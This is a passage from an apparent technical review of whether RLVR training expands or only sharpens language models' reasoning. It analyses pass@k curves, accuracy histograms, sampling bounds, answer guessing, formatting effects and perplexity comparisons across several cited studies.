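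Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, base their theory and experiments on multiplying the success rates of individual steps. They call a problem infeasible for a model if none of 128 samples is correct, and feasible if at least one in eight is. In their example, a model solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time if each step succeeds 30% of the time, and 17% of the time if each step succeeds 70% of the time. Making each step more reliable can therefore be enough to turn an infeasible problem into a feasible one.

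Their test problems use four invented notations for algebra, so the models are unlikely to have seen them before. One writes ordinary addition in a cipher, one adds the letters on three rotors, one cancels opposite knitting instructions, and one combines moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained models for 100 GRPO steps on 12,800 problems with one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. The starting models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and nearly all were instruction-tuned.

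Training made 22.6% of the previously infeasible problems feasible, and the average success rate on those was about 60%. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy on each operation separately and multiplied the results. The correlation between this product and the measured accuracy on the whole problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

The experiment is good evidence that practice on single steps can make longer problems solvable, but weaker evidence that the starting model couldn't solve those problems. A problem with $s = 0.005$ has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 samples, but 1,024 samples would include a correct answer more than 99% of the time. The average reward also began near zero, even on single operations, so part of the early improvement could come from the models learning to format answers as the exact-match checker requires. And a high correlation doesn't establish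 that the success rate on a problem equals the product of the success rates on its steps, because the correlation would be just as high if the true rate were always half the product.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the model is as accurate within a chain as on a single step, that it never recovers from a mistake, and that it knows how to chain steps at all. In one synthetic setting, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL extended chains to more parts when the model had already seen two-part chains in supervised training, and that some such examples appeared essential. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that, in an arithmetic game, the way a problem splits into parts mattered more than its length, and evenly balanced problems were the easiest to learn.

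### When a correct step earns credit

Even a model that has all the right skills must learn which one to use at each step, from a reward that depends only on the final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) isolate this problem in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* Their model has a fixed set of skills, each of which fully determines the next token. Training can change only how often the model selects each skill at each of $S$ steps.

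They define a task-advantage ratio for each skill $j$ at each step:

$$\rho_j = \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{the model selects } j)}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{the model selects another skill})}$$

The expected update makes a skill more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if the ratio is below 1. Suppose the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step, every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true as the right choices become more common. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training then finds the right sequence, and that the number of updates needed grows roughly as $S^2$. Training also needs more updates when $\alpha$ is smaller or when the base model starts with a lower probability of the right choices.

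The condition holds, for instance, if each wrong choice halves the chance of a correct final answer. The right skill then has a ratio of at least 2 at every step, however long the chain is. Barzilai and colleagues think this resembles ordinary reasoning problems, where a partly correct solution has a better chance than a wholly wrong one.

In the opposite case, parity, the model reads $d$ bits and must report whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or an even number of ones. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. If the model starts with random choices, $\alpha$ is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about two in a million for 20 bits, and learning time grows exponentially with $d$.

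A weak base model can cause reinforcement learning to fail even on a tiny problem. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The answer "1, 1" is correct for both prompts, and "2, 2" is correct only for prompt 1. The model can't respond differently to the two prompts. Before training, it writes a 1 with probability $p_0$ at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability $p_0$, because the second digit must also be a 1. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)/2$. Writing 1 first is therefore the better choice only if $p_0$ is above one third. In that case training converges to a success rate of 100%, but if $p_0$ is below one third, it converges to 50%.

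At $p_0 = 0.3$, the base model writes the fully correct answer to prompt 2 in 9% of attempts, so a few dozen samples would probably include it. Training raises the average success rate from 33.5% to 50% but reduces success on prompt 2 to zero. Being reachable in the base model is therefore not enough for RLVR to reinforce a path, and the chain example suggests that it is not necessary either.

These results hold for a model that trains only on its correct answers, with no KL penalty and with skills that never change. They describe how a model learns to combine skills through RLVR, but do not show whether RLVR can create a new skill.

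### How training can erase rare correct answers

In the two-digit example, training loses a solution because a single policy has to handle two prompts, and this happens even with unlimited samples. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a different cause that depends on samples being scarce.

Zhou divides the base model's responses to a problem into a correct family with total probability $w$ and a wrong family with probability $1-w$, so $w$ equals $s$. Because the KL-penalized optimum would raise $w$ on every problem where it is above zero, it can't explain losses, but sampled training might. At $w = 0.02$, a group of 8 has no correct response 85% of the time, and such a group gives no signal. Updates on other problems still change the shared weights and make the model more confident in general. If those updates lower $w$ before the model has sampled enough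 correct responses, correct responses soon become too rare to reinforce.

To describe the end of this process, Zhou assumes a threshold $\tau$. The model commits entirely to the correct family if $w$ is at least $\tau$, and entirely to the wrong family if $w$ is below it. The change in the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is then

$$\Delta_k = \begin{cases} (1-w)^k & \text{if } w \ge \tau \\ -\left[1-(1-w)^k\right] & \text{if } w < \tau \end{cases}$$

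With 256 attempts, the base model solves a problem with $w = 0.02$ more than 99% of the time. If the threshold is 0.05, training reduces that rate to zero, but single-attempt accuracy on the problem falls by only 2 percentage points. When single-attempt accuracy is averaged across problems, gains on those above the threshold can easily outweigh this drop.

The formula follows almost immediately from the assumed threshold. Zhou doesn't claim that GRPO must behave this way, and Zhou's model leaves out partial progress, multiple kinds of correct solution and errors by the checker. But it does predict losses on problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but usually solves in a few hundred.

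Zhou's own experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fit that prediction. Zhou prevented most of the losses by adding a penalty that kept the trained model close to the base model on problems where none of eight base samples was correct. But the paper reports an average of 201 lost problems overall and 654 among the rarely solved ones alone, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same set of problems.

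## Evidence from repeated sampling: accuracy distributions and pass@k

Nearly everything in the theory depends on the base model's success probability $s(x)$ on each problem, which researchers can estimate by sampling the model many times and calculating the fraction of correct answers. If RLVR only makes solutions the base model can already reach more frequent, an RL model should solve almost no problems that its base model fails to solve in many attempts.

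### Estimating pass@k

If researchers drew exactly $k$ responses per problem, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts) would depend heavily on luck, so Yue and colleagues used a standard estimator from earlier work on code generation. It takes $n \ge k$ responses to a problem, of which $c$ are correct, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

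The fraction is the share of possible $k$-response selections that contain no correct response. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible selections, and 56 of them contain neither correct response. The estimate is $1 - 56/120$, or 0.53, and the benchmark score averages these estimates over all problems. Putting the observed accuracy of 0.2 into $1-(1-s)^k$ would give 0.49, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

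The estimator is steady when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, because it averages over many selections. At $k = n$ there is only one selection, so a problem counts as 1 if any response was correct and as 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, for example 128 for the Minerva benchmark and 1,024 for AIME24 (the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition). Luck therefore matters most at the right-hand end of a curve, where base models overtake RL models. For example, if both models have $s = 0.001$ on a problem, then with 1,024 samples each there is a 23% chance that only the base model appears to solve it and the same chance that only the RL model does.

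### Reading an accuracy histogram

An accuracy histogram sorts the problems by the fraction of sampled responses that were correct. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

| Success probability | Problems, base model | Problems, RL model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50 |

The mean of the histogram is pass@1, which is 19% for the base model and 48% for the RL model. With many attempts, a model will almost certainly solve every problem on which its accuracy is above zero, so pass@k approaches 100% minus the share of problems at zero. This limit is 70% for the base model and 64% for the RL model. The RL model leads by 60.5% to 56% at 10 attempts, and the base model leads from 16 attempts onwards.

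A histogram doesn't show which problems changed accuracy, so the six extra problems at zero could mean that six fell to zero, or that ten fell to zero and four rose above it. A measured accuracy of zero is also consistent with a wide range of success probabilities. A problem with $s = 0.001$ has an 88% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 samples, and then it is indistinguishable from one with $s = 10^{-8}$.

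### What Yue and colleagues found

On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, many of them in physics, the histograms for Qwen2.5-7B and its RL version looked like the invented example. After RLVR, more problems had accuracies near 1 and fewer had accuracies around 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had an accuracy of zero. Yue and colleagues concluded that the average improved because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The pass@k curves crossed on all their mathematics benchmarks. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the base version led by about 9 percentage points on Minerva at 128 attempts. On AIME24, two stronger RL models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased.

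The clearest numbers come from their own training run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH training: pass@1 | pass@256 | Omni-MATH test: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
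| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of 58 problems. From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. This suggests that the later steps mostly fitted the model to its 2,000 training problems.

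Some results from early in training don't fit the statement that base models consistently win at large $k$. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and all six ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on MATH500. The best, RLOO, reached 97.4%, solving six more problems than the base model. One algorithm, Reinforce++, was also ahead on both parts of Omni-MATH, by about half a point. These differences are small enough to be luck.

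Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For code, they gave results for part of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, solved 23 problems and the RL model solved 20. Those 20 included one problem the starting model hadn't solved, problem 430, so the RL model missed four that the starting model had solved.

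RLVR usually makes a model's token choices less varied, even at the same temperature, which could explain some of these losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its average entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training (coefficient 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Such a penalty can't reduce coverage at the theoretical optimum, so this run was evidently far from that optimum.

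A test that never finds new abilities might be unable to detect them. Yue and colleagues had a control for this, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and should have gained new abilities by training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every $k$, whereas the curve of an RL model with the same starting point was not. Pass@k can therefore detect a large expansion in the problems a model can solve, but it might miss a small one, such as a new method that makes only a few more problems solvable.

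### Counting gains and losses

Two models can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones. In one comparison in *The Invisible Leash?*, two models each solved 12 problems on a language test, but only 10 of these were the same. The paper therefore places each problem in one of four categories: preservation (both the starting model and the RL model solve it), expansion (only the RL model does), shrinkage (only the starting model does) and "out of support" (neither does).

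| RL model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The sampling budgets were much larger than those of Yue and colleagues. The first five models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each science, code, logic or factual question. OLMo made 256 attempts per problem and was tested only on mathematics. None of the starting models was purely pretrained. ProRL, for example, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so its preserved solutions may come from distillation.

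Every model lost more problems than it gained. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and a split of 48 gains to 175 losses would be extremely unlikely. The splits for Phi-4 and OLMo are close enough to even that chance could explain them.

The ratio of 175 to 48 partly reflects how many problems were in each group. ProRL's starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed on 841. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the first group (175) and gained 5.7% of the second (48), so the rates of loss and gain were similar. Some benchmarks had few or no unsolved problems to gain. The starting model had solved 498 of the 500 problems in MATH500 and all 40 in AMC23, another competition set.

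The largest numbers of attempts, up to 16,384, were for Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that is not in the table. On a set of dice problems, ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved every problem within 32 attempts. Its starting model solved none in 4 attempts, 54% in 2,048, 86% in 4,096 and 100% in 8,192. If sampling had stopped at 2,048 attempts, nearly half of these problems would have seemed solvable only by the RL-trained model.

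On three other puzzles, the RL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. In boxnet, a planning task, it solved 49.2% of the problems within 16,384 attempts, compared with 34.5% for the starting model. In a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, its lead shrank from 88 percentage points at one attempt to 10 at 4,096, so more attempts might have closed the gap. The starting model's score on that task jumped from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048. A true pass@k curve gets flatter as $k$ grows, so the measured scores must be quite noisy.

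The paper also repeats the comparison with imitation under tighter control. It trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates written solutions, and separately with DAPO. On the three largest benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, SFT gained 92 problems and lost 45, while DAPO gained 43 and lost 107. DAPO was often better with few attempts. On Minerva it led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256. DAPO had net gains on AIME 2024 and 2025, but only of one and two problems, out of 30 in each set. SFT had more information to learn from, because it gets the worked solutions and DAPO gets only a check of the final answer.

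### What a run of failures rules out

When a model fails in all $n$ attempts, $s$ could still be above zero. The largest value $u$ that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which such a run of failures has a 5% chance:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $\ln 20$ (2.996), rounded. After 256 failures, $s$ could be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,024, as high as 0.29%. *The Invisible Leash?* gives a bound of about 0.037% for 8,192 failures.

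ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved nine mathematics problems on which its starting model had failed 8,192 times. If we call a solution reachable when 1,024 attempts would probably find it, 8,192 failures are good evidence that no correct solution was reachable. Even at the upper bound on the starting model's success rate, another 1,024 attempts would have only a 31% chance of success. These problems bear on the claim that RL models use only reachable paths because they are the study's best candidates for solutions that were out of reach before training.

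The 95% confidence level applies only to a problem picked in advance. The nine problems came from a search through 1,547, and such a search will turn up a few where the starting model was merely unlucky. Sampling the starting model again on just those nine would address this. The bound also can't distinguish between very small probabilities. After 8,192 failures, $s$ could be one in ten thousand or one in a billion, and the two would imply very different amounts of change from training.

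Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the other direction, starting from problems that RL training had fixed. They took 29 grade-school problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and its RL version got right. Then they sampled the base model 64 times on each:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
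| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems, so none of these gains was a new ability in the sense of a newly solvable problem. But this was an easy test for the claim that RL only elicits what the base model can do, because a single greedy failure is weak evidence about $s$, and the base model turned out to solve these problems in almost a quarter of single attempts. The result is a good reason not to treat greedy failures as missing abilities, but it has little bearing on problems with $s$ below one in a thousand.

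### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Large sampling budgets make it easier to find rare correct solutions, but also easier to guess the correct answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts and more than 99.9% within 8,192. A language model doesn't guess uniformly, but a high pass@k on AIME is weak evidence of sound reasoning unless someone reads the responses.

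Yue and colleagues read some of the responses to check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. For each model, they took the problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and inspected every response with a correct final answer. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one response with correct reasoning for 24 of them, and the RL model for 23. For AIME24, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because these looked guessable, as the base model sometimes gave the right answer without writing any reasoning. Seven of the remaining problems were hard for the base model. Excluding one ambiguous case, it had a correct chain of thought for five of six, compared with four of six for the RL model. On problems with images, both models had a correct chain of thought for seven of eight.

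So the base model's rare successes weren't all luck. But the AIME sample is tiny, and five out of six is compatible with a true rate of little more than 40%. The check also depends on what counts as correct. The paper prints two of the base model's responses, hand-picked from 2,048 samples, as examples of correct reasoning on hard AIME24 problems. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. Later it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A lenient reader could credit the model with the method because it used the right equation, but a strict reader would call the derivation wrong.

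*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* addresses this concern with a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if its final answer is correct and its chain of thought (CoT) is logically accurate and complete. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that $c$ is the number of responses that meet both conditions. Because there were too many solutions to check by hand, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times. The paper reports results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be positive.

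The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained with DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, but the RL model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model soon produced sound solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva, which the paper attributes to the training data, which consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

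The paper also explains why a reward based only on the final answer can still improve the reasoning. Suppose 5% of responses have sound reasoning, and sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. With large groups, GRPO then gives sound responses an average advantage of about +2.2 and flawed ones about −0.1. This holds only on average, and training also reinforces any flawed shortcut that usually produces the right answer. After the paper's repeat of the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

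Errors by the judge could make the gap look too small or too large. At $K = 1{,}024$, with 1,024 samples per problem, a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one response. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, the gap will look too small, because the base model produces more flawed solutions with correct answers and so gains more. If the judge sometimes rejects sound reasoning, the base model can lose more, because it may have only one or two sound solutions to a hard problem. The base model may also write short solutions that skip steps, and the requirement that solutions be "complete" counts against these even when the idea is right. The gap appeared under all three voting rules, so random errors by the judge probably don't explain it, but a consistent preference for the RL model's way of writing could.

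These results weaken the case for using pass@k on AIME as evidence about reasoning paths, because the answers are easy to guess. They don't show that RLVR created the sound paths. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and by the 3/n bound, a base model with no accepted solution in 1,024 samples could still produce one as often as about once in every 340 attempts.

Code provides the best reply to the objection that base models reach correct answers by guessing, since a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on coding problems. *AceReason-Nemotron*, however, reported that its RL-trained model kept a lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench v6 up to 1,024 attempts, and suggested that base models mostly guess. But *The Invisible Leash* found that with 2,048 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 83 of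 that benchmark's 131 problems and its starting model solved 84.

### Formatting and familiar test problems

A checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. RLVR quickly teaches a model the required format, so its gain over an untrained model can come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Du and colleagues measured the two separately for the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After a short period of RL training, the share of responses in the right format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in special tags or a box, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when format was ignored. Much longer training improved mathematical accuracy somewhat, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

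Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, such examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the RL model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500 they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the way to the RL model's 61.4%.

Poor formatting lowers a base model's whole pass@k curve, but it most weakens claims that RL training lets a model solve problems the base model cannot. Suppose a base model reaches the correct answer to a problem in 0.5% of its attempts, and 9% of its responses have the right format. If correctness and formatting are independent, its measured success rate is 0.045%. The chance that 1,024 attempts all fail rises from 0.6% to 63%, so a study would probably record the problem as one the base model cannot solve.

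*The Invisible Leash?* found this kind of mismatch in Reasoning Gym, which ProRL had used for training. The starting model wrote palindromes with spaces between the letters, or answered "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker expected only the factors. The paper clarified the prompts and converted such answers before checking them, so the expansions it reports are those that remained after these corrections. Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompt, which worked against their own conclusion, since examples might have let the base models overtake the RL models with fewer samples.

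If a benchmark's problems and solutions were in the pretraining data, a base model can score higher by recalling answers that it couldn't work out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* raises this possibility for MATH500 and AMC23. Without knowing Qwen2.5's training data, nobody can tell whether the base model solves those problems because they are easy or because it has seen them. AIME 2025 appeared after Qwen2.5's training cutoff, and the gap in CoT-Pass@K between the base and RL-trained models was especially large on that benchmark.

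Recall of memorized answers would make a base model's coverage look broad and leave few unsolved problems on which an RL model could show a gain. But it can't explain the results on freshly generated puzzles. On several Reasoning Gym tasks, the starting model caught up after hundreds or thousands of attempts, as it usually does.

### Solving the same problem in a different way

All the counts so far are of problems, and two models can solve the same problem by different paths. If a base model always added the squared binomial coefficients and its RL model always used the committee argument, the problem would still count as preserved. Checking the base model's reasoning for errors wouldn't reveal the difference, because both methods are correct.

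Conversely, a model can solve a problem for the first time without using any new step, as in the example of the twenty-step solution. *The Invisible Leash?* suggests this explanation for some of the expansions it reports. Graph colouring, for example, requires many small decisions, and the starting model may get most of them right but rarely all of them in one response.

To compare paths, a study has to sort the solutions to each problem by how they work. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) partly does this for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It groups similar responses to the same mathematics problem and counts the distinct groups before and after training. RL mainly reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, whereas SFT increased the number of distinct correct ones. The paper also represents the responses as a graph whose nodes are individual reasoning steps. RL concentrated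 the model's reasoning on fewer steps, while SFT spread it over more.

This fits the view that RL sharpens what the base model does, and it bears more directly on the claim about paths than any count of solved problems does. But counting groups doesn't establish that every group in the RL model's output also occurs in the base model's. Two responses can look different but use the same idea, or share most of their text but differ in the one step that matters. A method missing from the base model's samples may also just be rare. The 3/n bound applies to each method separately, so if none of 1,024 responses used a committee argument, we could conclude only that the base model probably uses one less than 0.3% of the time, even if it often solves the problem by adding squares.

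## Evidence from perplexity: scoring trained models' answers with the base model

Repeated sampling finds a reasoning path only if the base model writes it, which takes a huge number of attempts when the path is rare. Perplexity scoring avoids this search because the base model only scores a response the RL model has already written. Yue and colleagues used it to ask whether the base model could produce the RL model's reasoning paths, which their counts of solved problems had left open.

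### Two competition problems

Yue and colleagues picked two problems at random from AIME24. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each problem, and so did SimpleRL-Qwen2.5-7B, a version that another group had trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. OpenAI's o1 wrote 8 responses for comparison. Yue and colleagues then calculated the perplexity of the responses under the base model.

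The perplexities of the RL responses closely matched the lower part of the base model's range. In the slides for their talk, Yue and colleagues observe that RL responses "are not surprising to the base model" and conclude that they "already exist in the base model's distribution". The observation fairly describes 32 responses, but the conclusion depends on the total probability of a line of reasoning across all its wordings, which perplexity doesn't measure.

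RL responses might also fall in the lower part of the range simply because RLVR stops the model from writing nonsense. Yue and colleagues note that base models often write unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples, and their prompts contained none. Nonsense tends to have a high perplexity, so even if RLVR only removed it, the remaining responses would sit lower in the range, whatever reasoning they used.

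Yue and colleagues didn't report separate perplexities for correct and wrong responses, or for short and long ones. This matters because many of the responses were probably wrong. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of producing no correct answer in 16 responses. In the coverage test on the same 30 problems, the RL model solved 19, so the chance that two randomly chosen problems were both among those 19 is 39%. If either problem was not among them, the RL responses to it were almost certainly all wrong, and a low perplexity for wrong answers is not evidence about paths to correct ones.

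Using AIME24 also limits the test. The RL model solved no AIME24 problem that the base model had missed, so none of the scored responses could be a correct answer to a problem that only the RL model had solved. The experiment could still have revealed a new method for a problem the base model already solved. But even if all 16 RL responses to a problem used a familiar method, an unfamiliar one could make up as much as 17% of the RL model's output on that problem.

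Yue and colleagues draw no conclusion in their text from the o1 responses, which could have helped interpret the result for the RL model. If the base model also gave o1's solutions low perplexity, that would suggest that any competent solution gets low perplexity and that the result for the RL model is uninformative. High perplexity would be harder to interpret, because o1 differs from Qwen in wording and layout as well as reasoning.

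### Larger comparisons

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, made a similar comparison on MATH500, which has 500 problems instead of two. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model and compared it with a version of the same model trained with GRPO on the MATH training problems. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability per token under the base model. This is the negative natural log of perplexity, so a perplexity of 1.20 corresponds to −0.18.

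The base model's responses varied widely in likelihood, while the GRPO responses were heavily concentrated at the high-likelihood end. Karan and Du also included power sampling, a method that draws unusually probable responses from the base model without training it. These responses also had higher likelihoods than ordinary base responses, but were more spread out than the GRPO ones.

The histogram supports the claim that RL responses can be very predictable to the base model much better than two problems do. But it doesn't show whether this holds for correct reasoning specifically, because it combines right and wrong answers in proportions that differ between the models. On MATH500, the base model answered 49.6% of the problems correctly and the GRPO model 78.5%. Suppose correct responses from both models had a perplexity of 1.15 and wrong ones 1.35. The average perplexity would be about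 1.25 for the base model and 1.19 for the GRPO model, even though training hadn't changed how either kind of response was written.

Without a separate histogram for correct responses, we can't tell whether the concentration that Karan and Du found already existed among correct responses before RL or arose because the RL model narrowed its choice among them.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, provide some evidence for narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. As training progressed, they measured perplexity in both directions on part of MATH500:

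| Writer of the responses | Model that scored them | Perplexity during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL model at each stage | Base model | Fell |
| Base model, all responses | RL model at each stage | Rose |
| Base model, correct responses only | RL model at each stage | Rose, and was higher than for all responses |

During RL training, the base model's perplexity on the RL model's responses fell, while the RL model's perplexity on the base model's responses rose. We would expect this if training concentrated probability on a small part of what the base model writes. After about 300 steps of the same training, the RL model's average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's. Lower base-model perplexity on the RL model's responses can therefore accompany a loss of coverage.

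The rise in perplexity for all the base model's responses is weak evidence by itself. Samples drawn from a model at temperature 1 have, on average, at least as high a log-probability under that model as under any other, so almost any training would raise the perplexity of the base model's responses.

The rise in perplexity for the base model's correct responses is more informative, because it indicates that GRPO did more than remove wrong answers. Pure filtering would have made every correct response more probable, so their perplexity would have fallen slightly. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend on the training problems, using four responses per problem that they had sampled from the base model before training.

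They explain this by how policy gradients treat rare answers. Suppose a model has one adjustable score $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$. In an average update with step size $\eta$, the score changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - s)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's current probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $s$ is the total probability of the correct answers. An answer with a tenth of the probability gets a tenth of the increase, because the model samples it a tenth as often.

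For example, a model might give one wrong answer a probability of 89% and two correct answers probabilities of 10% and 1%. If we apply this rule in small steps until the model is right 99% of the time, the likelier correct answer rises to 98.6%. The rarer one falls to 0.4%, less than half its original probability, even though the model received the full reward whenever it sampled that answer. Filtering would have kept the two correct answers in a ten-to-one ratio, leaving the rarer one at about 9%.

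This is a toy calculation, because in a language model, updating one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. But it shows how training can make some of the base model's correct responses less probable while accuracy rises. This sharpens the distribution more strongly than filtering does, which fits the view that RLVR narrows what the base model does.

Nguyen and colleagues then divided the problems by whether training had raised or lowered average accuracy. Before training, the base model's correct responses had lower perplexity on problems where accuracy later rose than on problems where accuracy later fell. They conclude that RLVR reinforces solutions already likely under the base model and suppresses less likely ones. The pattern resembles Zhou's threshold model, in which the trained model stops solving problems that the base model rarely solves.

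However, the perplexity of a correct response doesn't measure the chance of writing one. The difference between the two groups is consistent with the proposed explanation, but difficulty could also produce it, if harder problems have less predictable solutions and performance on them is also more likely to get worse for other reasons.

### Scoring reasoning that neither model wrote

Base and RL responses differ in wording as well as reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference in reasoning. *The Invisible Leash?* instead takes reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and scores the same text with both ProRL and its starting model. The starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

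The table groups the problems by the paper's categories of shrinkage (lost), expansion (gained) and out of support (never solved). In each cell, the first number is the perplexity under the starting model and the second is the perplexity under ProRL:

| Problems | Author of the reasoning | AIME24 | AIME25 | OlympiadBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.39 → 1.70 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
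| Lost | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.54 → 1.98 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| Gained | DeepSeek-R1 | none | none | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| Gained | Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| Never solved | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.75 → 2.15 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
| Never solved | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 6.05 → 9.76 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

Perplexity rose on the problems ProRL lost and fell on those it gained, but the rise isn't good evidence that ProRL lost the particular reasoning the lost problems require. Perplexity also rose on problems that neither model solved, where there was no ability to lose, and for each author and benchmark it rose by a larger factor on these than on the lost problems. Training evidently made ProRL worse at predicting these two authors in general. The table has no figures for problems that both models solved, which would have shown how much perplexity rises when the ability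 remains.

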